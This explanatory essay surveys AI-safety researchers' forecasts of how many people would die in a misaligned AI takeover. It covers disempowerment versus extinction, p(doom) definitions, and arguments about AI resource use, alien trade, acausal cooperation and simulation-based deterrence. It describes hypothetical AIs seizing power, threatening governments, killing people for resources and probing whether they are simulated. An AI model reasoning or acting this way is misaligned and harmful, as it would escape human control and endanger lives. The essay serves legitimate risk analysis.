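# Researchers who expect people to survive an AI takeover and still treat it as urgent

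## Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many of them worry about an AI takeover, in which systems with the wrong goals gain power over the world and humans cannot win it back. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a takeover to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's team for aligning language models, and the researchers Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt think a takeover could well happen but doubt that it would kill everyone. They still rank preventing it among the most urgent problems.

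Losing control to AI and dying as a result are separate events with separate probabilities, and much of the disagreement among these researchers is about how far those probabilities differ. Public discussion of AI risk tends to treat the two as one event, so newcomers are often puzzled that someone can expect people to survive a takeover and still treat it as urgent.

### What counts as a takeover

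An AI is misaligned when its goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Ordinary faults, such as a chatbot inventing a citation, do not qualify because the chatbot is not pursuing a goal that its developers would be appalled by.

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power held by civilisations that began on Earth. The definition excludes three cases. In the first, a group of humans controls the AIs, as when a government uses them to stage a coup, so the takeover is a human one. In the second, the AIs got their power by trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deal. In the third, digital post-humans (human minds running as software, for instance) hold an appreciable share of the power.

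Christiano uses "takeover" more loosely, to mean that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping. This definition doesn't require a sudden seizure of power. He also counts the case where the AI that people build behaves well enough but then builds a smarter AI, and the takeover happens later.

### Four outcomes

Extinction, in which every human dies as a result of the takeover, is the worst outcome for the people alive at the time, or close to it. Greenblatt sets a 300-year limit on this and, because the AI may have very advanced technology, also defines what counts as death. Rewiring someone's brain without consent counts if it produces a very different person. Scanning someone into a computer against their will also counts, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. A scan that the person agreed to does not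 count as death. If humans make an informed choice to die out when they could have carried on, that does not count as extinction.

Mass death with survivors is a different outcome that is easy to overlook. Billions of people might die in a war with AI systems, or in a failed takeover attempt, while others live on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction therefore needs its own argument. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some can adapt to terrible conditions. To argue that AI could cause extinction, one has to show that it could start a global disaster, and also why nobody could stop it, why no group could live through it and why nothing could preserve the survivors. They also describe a permanent collapse of civilisation, in which people remain but can no longer restore a viable future.

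Humans could also survive but no longer decide their collective future, which the literature usually calls disempowerment. Their lives could vary enormously, from a remnant sheltering on a ruined planet to a case Nathan Barnard points out in *Taboo P(doom)*, where nobody dies and everyone lives very well, but humanity misses almost all of the value that the future could have held.

Finally, people may survive and stay in control. Alignment researchers are working for this outcome, but people in control can still start wars or build a tyranny.

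Philosophers usually define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of most of the value that humanity's future could have had. Extinction would normally qualify, but so would permanent disempowerment, even if it were painless. The definition is not settled. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys four broad approaches, only one of which defines the term by human extinction. To most people, "existential" suggests a threat to existence, so they can easily mistake a warning about lost potential for a warning about death.

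Christiano distinguishes dying from having a bad future before he answers questions about the odds, because people often confuse the two. He thinks AI systems could take over without killing everyone, and that the result might not even be terrible by some objective standard. He still considers a takeover pretty bad in expectation, because humanity would have given up control over its own destiny.

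Christiano also distinguishes between dying now and dying later from something else. AI might kill nobody but speed up technological change so much that, for example, a more destructive war kills most people soon afterwards. He would not describe those deaths as coming "from AI", though he doubts that this would much comfort the people affected. The distinction matters for interpreting forecasts, because a forecast of deaths in the decade after powerful AI arrives will include deaths that no takeover caused.

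### The trouble with "p(doom)"

Researchers and journalists often combine takeover, disempowerment and extinction into a single number called "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe. The term began as insiders' shorthand, but by September 2026 lawmakers, investors and millions of other people were asking about it, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The immediate cause was a public row in which Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Unlike Hubinger, many people who quote a p(doom) don't say which outcome they mean or over what period.

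Suppose two forecasters, Mara and Tom, have compared notes and agree about everything that could happen:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and everyone dies | 5% |
| Takeover, most people die, and the survivors have no control | 10% |
| Takeover, nearly everyone lives, but without control | 25% |
| No takeover, and humans stay in control | 60% |

Mara and Tom agree about the future but define "doom" differently. Mara thinks it means extinction, so she reports a p(doom) of 5%. Tom thinks it means losing control for good, so he adds up the first three rows and reports 40%. A colleague who shared their forecast but reserved the word for outcomes in which most people die would say 15%. A journalist who interviewed Mara and Tom would mistake their definitions for an eightfold disagreement about the future.

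The same table yields other numbers that are easy to confuse. The chance of extinction is 5% overall, but *given* a takeover it is 5 in 40, or 12.5%. Expected fatalities are the average share of people who die, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If four in five people die in the second row and a negligible number in the third, expected fatalities given a takeover are 12.5% from extinction plus 20% from the second row, or 32.5% of humanity.

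This kind of confusion has appeared in published work. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported, Christiano spoke of both "a 50-50 chance of doom" and a 10 to 20% chance of takeover with many or most humans dead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) wrongly lists his 50% figure among experts' estimates of human extinction.

Survey questions can combine extinction with disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports responses to questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%. This is good evidence of widespread worry, but it doesn't show how many respondents expect people to die.

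### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives a short case for expecting an AI that has taken over to kill people, even though they can no longer stop it. The post considers an AI that is indifferent to humans and can better achieve its goals, whatever they are, with more resources.

Soares first argues that an AI could burn plants, animals and people for the energy they store. He recalls that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times the energy one could collect from a square metre of sunlight in a day, though he warns that he has not checked the calculation in years. A little extra energy early on would let the AI think, build and launch its space probes sooner. Probes that leave sooner can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant ones out of reach.

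Soares gives two answers to the objection that the AI could leave Earth alone and get its energy elsewhere, since the biosphere holds very little compared with the rest of the universe. First, the Sun is also a rich source of energy, and if the AI encloses it in solar collectors or takes it apart, Earth freezes and people die even if the AI never touches them. Second, the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and the biosphere is worth harvesting whenever it yields more energy than harvesting it uses.

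Soares also makes an argument that does not depend on energy. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could seriously rival the first even though humans alone could not. The AI could prevent this by watching everyone closely, or it could make all its infrastructure proof against whatever they came up with, but he thinks killing them would be easier.

Soares doubts that people could survive by making themselves useful and trading with an AI, because he expects that a sufficiently capable one could rearrange the matter in a human body into a better trading partner. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically once people had cars. Horses still exist largely because some people like them.

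The argument depends mostly on the AI being "indifferent" to human survival. An AI that gives survival exactly zero weight would kill people for any gain, however tiny, so pointing out how little energy Earth has to offer does not answer the argument. If the AI gives survival even a minute weight, the size of the gain matters a great deal, and Christiano and Greenblatt base their case for survivors on that possibility.

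In his post, Soares explicitly assumes a "truly indifferent" AI and describes what it would do. When commenters pressed him, he acknowledged that this alone does not show that everyone will probably die, because one must also show that AI is unlikely to care about people at all. He believes that too, since he thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, but he does not argue for it there.

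Greenblatt and Christiano disagree with Soares about whether the AI would be indifferent to human survival, but they largely agree with him about what indifference would lead to. Greenblatt agrees that if AIs held effectively all power, and had no reason of their own or from anyone else to keep humans alive, all humans would die. He thinks the most likely cause would be industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans or strip the planet for material. In a reply to Soares's post, Christiano likewise found it more plausible that runaway industry would wreck the climate than that people would freeze because a shell of solar collectors blocked the sunlight.

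### Disempowerment as the danger

One of the most detailed statements of the case for worrying about AI takeover does not rest on extinction. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them (65%).
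2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
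6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

These probabilities multiply to about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in 2022. Extinction is not on the list. Carlsmith mentions it as an extreme means of disempowering people when he discusses how AI systems might gain power, and he adds that a system could also get most of the way to power peacefully, such as by selling valuable goods and services. Arguing that a takeover would leave survivors therefore does not refute his argument. In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) similarly argues that many of Yudkowsky's arguments still lead to disempowerment even if the AI cares just enough to keep humanity around.

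Without extinction, the argument depends heavily on the sixth premise, which Carlsmith admits he has not thought about very much. Someone could reject it by arguing that highly intelligent minds tend to arrive at good goals, so a future run by AI would be fine. Carlsmith doubts this. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over the AI systems they build, and he allows that sharing power with them may turn out to be right, but he objects to this being forced on people before they understand what is at stake.

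The word "disempowerment" can also mislead. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings it could have in arguments like this one and finds that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Nesov observes that plenty of people already feel disempowered and feel fine. A warning about losing control of humanity's future may not alarm them unless it comes with an explanation of why that loss would be bad.

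## Who holds the view and what odds they give

People speculated that an AI might spare humans long before anyone put odds on it. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it in 2007 on SL4, an early message board about superintelligent AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later touched on a version of it. Nelson and Bostrom were considering whether an AI might hold back because it could not rule out living in a simulation, not forecasting how many people would survive a takeover.

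In 2022 several researchers warned that AI might disempower or defeat humanity, which left open whether people would survive. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to Yudkowsky's published list of reasons for expecting ruin. Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", and thought this much more likely than people killing themselves with destructive technologies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes, 2022) that disaster was likely unless people took specific measures against it. His colleague Ajeya Cotra also wrote about AI takeover that year.

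Soares was more definite, writing in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022) that if people built superintelligences without understanding much about how they reason, these would "kill literally everyone". His readers replied at length, but mostly about aliens, consciousness and how good a universe run by AI would be. The clear statements that many people might survive a takeover, with odds, date from 2023.

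### Christiano's figures

In April 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. This total combines a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build with a 7% chance of a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build.

He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI able to make human labour obsolete. That comprised 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within those ten years. That total combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other mistakes made while technology was changing very fast, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

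Dividing 11% by 22% gives about even odds that most people die if there is a takeover. The division is fair because Christiano counts the whole 22% towards the 46%, so the 11% and the 22% cover the same ten years. His figures also imply a 26% chance that the future is ruined but most people are still alive at the end of the decade. That is more than half of the 46%, which helps explain the "50-50 chance of doom" in his podcast interview.

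None of these figures is the probability that everyone dies. "Most humans" could mean 60% of them or all of them. Christiano does not consistently distinguish the two, since he labels the 9% "extinction" when he adds up the 46%.

He also warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously, saying that they had half a significant figure and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring to him even on that, still less on the rest. If the 11% and the 22% are both that imprecise, the even odds based on them rule out little except near-certainty in either direction.

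He was arguing against near-certainty, though. In his reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he thought a takeover reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Shulman wrote in the same discussion that he agreed with this reply "approximately in full". Shulman rejected the claim that an AI would almost certainly kill everyone and thought that humans might well keep a small share of the world's resources, but he gave no number of his own.

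### How Greenblatt's estimates moved

In a more detailed forecast, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that in those cases it would kill everyone. Multiplying the two gives a one-in-three chance of extinction if such a takeover happens.

Another commenter asked why Greenblatt's estimate was as high as 50%, given his own arguments for survival. Greenblatt replied that the numbers were very rough and that, after a bit more thought, he put the chance that more than 99% of people are killed nearer to one in three. He later added a note to his original comment, lowering that figure to perhaps 20% and putting the chance that more than half of people die at 40%. If he still thought two-thirds of the cases in which more than 99% die would end in extinction, his estimate of the chance of extinction had fallen to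 about 13%.

In 2024, while commenting on MIRI's communications strategy, he estimated a 25 to 50% chance that "we all die" would describe the situation well if a superintelligent AI with almost totally alien goals took over completely. He assumed that people are not living in a simulation. The estimate doesn't necessarily mean he had returned to his earlier pessimism, because an AI with almost totally alien goals is a harder case than misaligned AI in general, and he counted some outcomes in which a tiny fraction of people survive with negligible control as fitting that description.

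In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025, he estimated around a 25% chance of human extinction if AI takes over, and expected fatalities of around 50%. His estimates have gone both up and down, but he never came close to thinking that everyone would almost certainly die.

In 2023 he did not count it as killing if the AI froze everyone's brains and revived them later, or if it let everyone live out a normal lifespan but did not let human civilisation continue after that. Soares finds it plausible that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he would still say that the people had died, as he would if the AI replaced humanity with an optimised imitation. This disagreement over what counts as death explains some of the gap between their odds.

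### Levin's objection

John Clark Levin, who has a high opinion of Greenblatt's work overall, replied in 2026 that outcomes would be much more extreme. He expects superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone:

- 63% that it kills under 1% of people
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%
- 29% that it kills everyone, or keeps a tiny remnant alive in zoo-like conditions

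He adds that expected fatalities given a takeover are around 89%. He does not show the calculation, but the figure follows if none of the 63% involves a takeover and half of humanity dies, on average, in the middle cases. The first three figures then give 29% plus 4%, divided by 37%, or 89%. On this reading, Levin's forecast of few deaths is mostly a forecast that no takeover happens. Christiano assigns half of his 22% to takeovers that most people survive, while Levin gives such takeovers a very low probability.

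Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If they saw that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans, they would resist desperately. Either they would win before the AI had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For an AI to kill billions and leave the rest alone, it would need to care enough about humans to avoid wiping them out, but not enough to avoid killing billions.

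He also argues that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres can follow. He makes a looser comparison with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority of them kill something like 35% or 50%. He doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would give up by sparing people, because today's models often misbehave by adopting a deluded or malicious persona.

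These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would kill hardly anyone. A crashing airliner has no preference about what happens to its passengers, whereas Christiano and Greenblatt get much of their hope from the chance that an AI would have some preference about what happens to people. Levin's point about resistance applies to a takeover with few deaths only if survivors would remain a serious threat after losing. Shulman had argued in 2023 that they would not, because an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to each human.

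Levin agrees with Greenblatt that their disagreement should not change what most people do about AI.

### Shlegeris and Barak

In a 2026 forum discussion, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, put the chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. He said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's 2025 account of what would follow. Taking Greenblatt's numbers at face value, that implies roughly a 9% chance of a takeover that begins in the next decade and leads to extinction, and expected fatalities from takeover of about 17% of humanity. Shlegeris said takeover was the main reason he expected massive human fatalities in that period.

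Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, writes in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He means that people could prevent it from taking over, not that they would survive a takeover. He gives no odds on what would happen to people if they failed to prevent one.

Barak gives the example of North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is now poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. He concludes that the damage a misaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. As a simplification, he measures intelligence by computing power, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. As long as the defenders have far more computing power than the attackers, aligned AIs should discover dangerous technologies first and have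 time to prepare. He says "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity.

One commenter objected that superintelligent AI might produce a century of technological progress in five years. The aligned systems would then have to find a defence against every lethal invention in time, and they might not be able to find them all. Stopping an asteroid is possible in principle, for example, but people in 1825 could not have done it with a few years' warning. Barak replied that he was not promising a good outcome. He was describing a world where the misaligned systems are completely dominated, as North Korea is by the United States, and he did not think a balance like the one between the American and Russian nuclear arsenals would be enough.

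Another commenter doubted that the good systems would hold such a lead, because the most powerful AI could copy itself widely and different systems might be misaligned for the same reason. Barak's argument would no longer apply in that case, which is the one Christiano's even odds are about.

Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) is another hopeful piece about avoiding the catastrophe in the first place. It draws heavily on his conversations with Christiano and Shulman, but he argues that danger is likely by default, though not certain.

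### Polls

Few polls separate mass death from loss of control. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which ran on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, did. Respondents estimated the odds of each if people build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can). The median answer was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without such a catastrophe. About 80% of respondents did not consider disempowerment to be doom.

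In the poll, 21 people answered the question about what counts as doom, 12 gave odds of a catastrophe, and only five to seven answered each of the last three questions. With so few answers, the poll is more useful as a collection of individual views than as a measure of opinion. One respondent gave 15% for mass death but 60% for disempowerment without it. Another rejected most of the outcomes between extinction and a good future, arguing that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead. Levin develops the same argument further.

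In a larger survey in February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The organisers did not ask everyone to estimate the two outcomes separately, so the survey does not help much with this question. One attendee did distinguish them, putting extinction below 10% and seeing a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

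### Which figures can be compared

All of these numbers are judgments. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so researchers can't yet measure a death rate or check who forecasts it well.

| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Will there be an AI takeover? | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Will most humans die because of a takeover? | 11% |
| Christiano, 2023 (implied) | Given a takeover, will most humans die? | about 50% |
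| Christiano, 2023 | Will humanity irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of powerful AI? | 46% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Given a takeover, will over 99% of people die? | 50%, then about 33% |
| Greenblatt, later note | Given a takeover, will over 99% of people die? | 20% |
| Greenblatt, later note | Given a takeover, will over half of people die? | 40% |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Given a full takeover by superintelligence with almost totally alien goals, does "we all die" describe it well? | 25–50% |
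| Greenblatt, 2025 | Given a takeover, what share of people die on average? | about 50% |
| Levin, 2026 | Given a takeover, what share of people die on average? | about 89% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | Will there be an AI takeover in the next ten years? | about 35% |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, 2025 | Given AGI, will there be mass loss of life? | 15% (median) |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, 2025 | Given AGI, will there be disempowerment without mass loss of life? | 15% (median) |

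Christiano's implied 50% and Greenblatt's 40% are estimates of nearly the same thing, and they differ by less than Christiano says his own numbers vary from day to day. Shlegeris's 35% is harder to compare with Christiano's 22%. Shlegeris gives a deadline in calendar years, so his figure also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, while Christiano starts counting only once it exists. The poll's figures are conditional on AGI, so they include worlds where no takeover happens and don't measure how deadly respondents think a takeover would be.

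Greenblatt's later note is compatible with his 2025 figure, although one gives 40% and the other 50%. If there is a 20% chance that over 99% of people die, and another 20% chance that between half and 99% do, expected fatalities could be from about 30% to 70%, depending on how many die in the milder cases. His 50% is in the middle of that range. Levin's 89% is well outside it, so he and Greenblatt disagree about how many people a takeover would kill.

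## Why they expect many people to survive

Christiano and Greenblatt expect survivors because they think an AI could easily have some reason to keep humans alive, and that even a weak one would often be enough. Their argument has four premises:

1. For an AI that has secured its power, keeping humans alive would use up a minute share of the resources it could ever reach.
2. Slight concern would therefore usually save people from the AI's industry. An AI has slight concern if it is willing to spend a tiny share of its resources, such as a billionth, on keeping humans alive.
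3. An AI could acquire slight concern in several ways, and some of them do not require it to care about people.
4. Other dangers, such as violence during the takeover, could kill billions but would probably leave survivors.

### The cost of keeping people alive

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. An AI that built up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so keeping Earth livable would slow it down, by closer to a month than a year. The energy stored in plants, animals and people, which Soares emphasised, is negligible by comparison.

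Delay reduces the number of galaxies an AI can reach. Suppose, for simplicity, that everything an AI could reach today became unreachable at a steady rate over ten billion years. A month's delay would then make it lose about one part in 120 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt similarly estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that this would mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.

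In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he sketched how an AI might keep people alive. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, move people into them, and then finish expanding. It would pause only if environmental damage threatened to kill people before they got inside. This would save the people but not Earth, whose oceans might boil while the survivors lived in shelters. To spare Earth as well, the AI could do more of its expansion in space, which he thinks would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one. Even with that delay, it would lose only about a billionth of its resources.

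The option that uses the fewest resources might be uploading, which means scanning everyone's brain and running the scans as software. Greenblatt first suggested that this might take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources. He later thought that gathering people for scanning might take about as long as gathering them into shelters, so uploading might save the AI little.

Looking after the survivors would take even less of an AI's resources than the delay. Greenblatt estimates that once an AI had spread across many galaxies, giving humanity an entire star would take far less than one part in a hundred billion billion of its resources. Soares worried that humans might build a rival superintelligence, but Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth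 of its resources.

Researchers who focus on extinction can accept that sparing people would take little of an AI's resources. Their dispute with researchers who expect survival is mainly about what the AI would want. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) considers an AI that encloses the Sun in solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by only about 4.5 parts in ten billion, but he does not expect it to leave one.

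### How much concern would be enough

Christiano compares the resources an AI would need to keep people alive with what people spend on things they barely care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total, and a billionth is about $100,000. He thinks most people and societies would spend much more than a trillionth on goals such as preserving the environment, not killing people they mostly don't care about, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

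The comparison helps show how even a weak motive could matter. An AI could keep people alive without being kind in any ordinary sense or ranking human survival near the top of its goals. It could do so even if it devoted all but a billionth of its resources to things people would find worthless.

But an AI that is willing to use some resources to keep people alive may still not get around to it. Greenblatt says that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well when these differ from everything else they are doing, even if they need few resources, because any task takes some attention and organisation. An AI running a vast industrial expansion might handle such tasks better, but he still counts this kind of neglect as a way that an AI's slight concern for people could fail to protect them.

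Slight concern also does little to prevent deaths in the takeover itself. Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of winning by one percentage point. Sparing them would then mean giving up a hundredth of everything it stood to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt thinks these deaths would be greatly reduced only if human survival were among the AI's main priorities.

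### Values from training

An AI might end up caring a little about people. Today's models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful, so much of their training involves people and what people want. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, and that most minds probably don't have very simple, coherent ones. He sees many plausible ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it and that it has dealt with.

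The messiness that makes it hard to give an AI the right goals also makes it hard to be sure that the AI would have no concern for humans at all. Christiano could see someone lowering the chance of slight concern to 50%, but not to 10%. This argument does not show that slight concern is likely, and messy preferences could also include a slight dislike of humans or a wish to do something unpleasant with them.

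Greenblatt goes further and thinks an AI is reasonably likely to have a small preference for respecting the wishes of intelligent beings that already exist, even if its developers do only the alignment work they need to sell it. As an example, he says that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by how much good they do overall, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. They care about the people living there as well as how the universe's matter ends up arranged. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not have this restraint.

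### Trade with aliens

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive to use in a trade. As it spread through space, it might meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built, and some of them might care what had happened to humanity. The AI could then offer them living humans, or the freedom of humans, in exchange for something it wanted.

Greenblatt thinks that almost everyone who could rescue humanity, including aliens, might have better uses for their resources, but that it could be enough for a tiny fraction of them to spend an appreciable share of their wealth on a rescue. He thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care about things like human survival, even if alignment is very hard, because some aliens may have been better at it than humans. The AI would also have to foresee a trade with them early enough to keep people alive until it could take place.

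A buyer might accept brain scans instead of living people. Greenblatt counts scans that nobody runs as deaths, but he thinks running some of them would take so few resources that any motive would be enough. He also expects buyers to care about what people want for themselves, and many people would not want an AI to scan them and sell the scans.

### Cooperation without contact

Most of the universe may be too far away for an AI ever to reach or receive a message from, but some researchers think the AI could still have reasons to cooperate with whoever lives there. The LessWrong wiki entry *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* credits the idea to Caspar Oesterheld, who introduced it in 2017 under a different name.

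Suppose an AI wants to build gold obelisks, and believes that a great many distant AIs reason much as it does but want other things. If it ignores the others' goals, it learns that they are probably doing the same. If it makes concessions to their goals that take few resources, it learns that they are probably making similar concessions, and that some of them are building obelisks. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, explain that on some theories of rational choice, the AI's decision counts as a kind of influence on the others, even though none of them observes another's behaviour.

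Keeping humans alive might be one of these concessions. Christiano thinks this reasoning would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. The argument works only if the AI treats its own choices as evidence in this way. Soares has found the idea unconvincing whenever he looked at it closely.

Greenblatt also gives acausal trade as a reason. In acausal trade, two parties who cannot communicate each work out what the other wants and act as if they had made a deal. The other party could be a version of humanity that solved alignment. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, history splits into many branches, and people might keep control in some and lose it in others. People in the branches where humans keep control could agree to give AIs some of what they want there if those AIs spare people in the branches where AIs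 take over.

### Cooperation with possible simulators

David Matolcsi proposes a concrete version of this in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity solves alignment and spreads through space, he argues, it should use a small part of its wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations should be convincing enough that an AI just capable of taking over cannot tell it is in one.

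When a simulated AI takes over, the simulators watch what it does. If it leaves people free on Earth, prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, and changes its own code so that it can never harm humans, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, they give it at most a server to run on.

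Suppose an AI that takes over in the real world wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a probability *p* that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one planet, Earth, with probability 1 − *p*. It should spare them if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is true when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Matolcsi thinks *p* could be much higher, because simulated takeovers would outnumber real ones if successful civilisations adopted the plan.

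The AI has to change its code while it is still unsure whether it is in the real world. It may later become confident that it is, but by then it can no longer harm people. Matolcsi would also reduce the AI's reward for each person it kills while taking over. This gives the AI only a little reason to avoid violence, because a few planets are worth very little to an AI competing for the whole reachable universe. Matolcsi agrees that the plan is not a sure defence and that the takeover could be especially deadly.

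The plan also requires a humanity that keeps control to hand over planets it could otherwise fill with people. Matolcsi acknowledges that this is a bad deal for someone who only wants as much total happiness as possible, but is willing to make it out of a more ordinary wish that friends and their children not die. The plan also depends on some civilisations succeeding at alignment, since otherwise nobody would run the simulations.

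### What could still kill people

Christiano expects violence during the takeover to be most dangerous if the AIs are fairly weak. They might threaten to kill people unless governments gave in, and then carry out the threats. They might also struggle to make humans harmless without killing them. Greenblatt adds that an AI could gain power but not complete control, and then kill most people to protect its position. Failed takeover attempts could also be deadly. Having many rogue AIs in different situations would make it more likely that at least one of them would benefit from starting a pandemic.

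But killing people can also make a takeover harder. It could provoke a stronger response, and an AI might need human allies until it has enough robots. Greenblatt finds it informative that human coups often kill surprisingly few people. Several readers objected that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want a population to rule. He replied that some dictators live mostly off mineral wealth and need few of their citizens, but conceded that AIs might gain more from indiscriminate killing. He also points to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an AI takeover. In his reading, killing people early would only have increased the AI's risks, and killing them by the end hardly affected its chances of taking over.

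Killing most people is also easier than killing everyone. Researchers describing their work in Scientific American considered a hypothetical disease that kills 99.99% of people. More than 800,000 would survive, and a few thousand could be enough to eventually revive the species. The researchers did not rule out extinction by disease, but an AI would have to reach communities that cut themselves off once the danger was clear. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. These points make extinction during a takeover less likely, but the number of deaths could still be very high.

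Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days could decide a war, even though it hardly matters to a civilisation that will last for billions of years. If two AIs are racing for the same resources and only one stops to build shelters for people, the other might take most of the resources. The first AI would then lose a large share of its future by sparing people, instead of a billionth.

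The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to both slow down, so the danger depends on whether they can make agreements and trust each other to keep them. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, one of Christiano's main reasons for expecting deaths is weaker.

An impatient AI, one that values the near future much more than the distant future, might refuse to wait. If it considers a reward next year worth 1% less than the same reward today, a month's delay reduces the reward's value by about one part in 1,200, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI is also less likely to take over. It would gain less from a plan that takes years, and it would be more willing to accept a deal that humans could offer immediately.

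Levin notes that electronics can survive in many more climates than humans can, so an AI that reshapes Earth for its own purposes could easily make it deadly to humans as a side effect. The AI's slight concern for humans is meant to prevent these deaths, but it may be missing or fail. Even an AI with no interest in growth might not be safe, because other AIs might want to expand or its other activities might kill people by accident.

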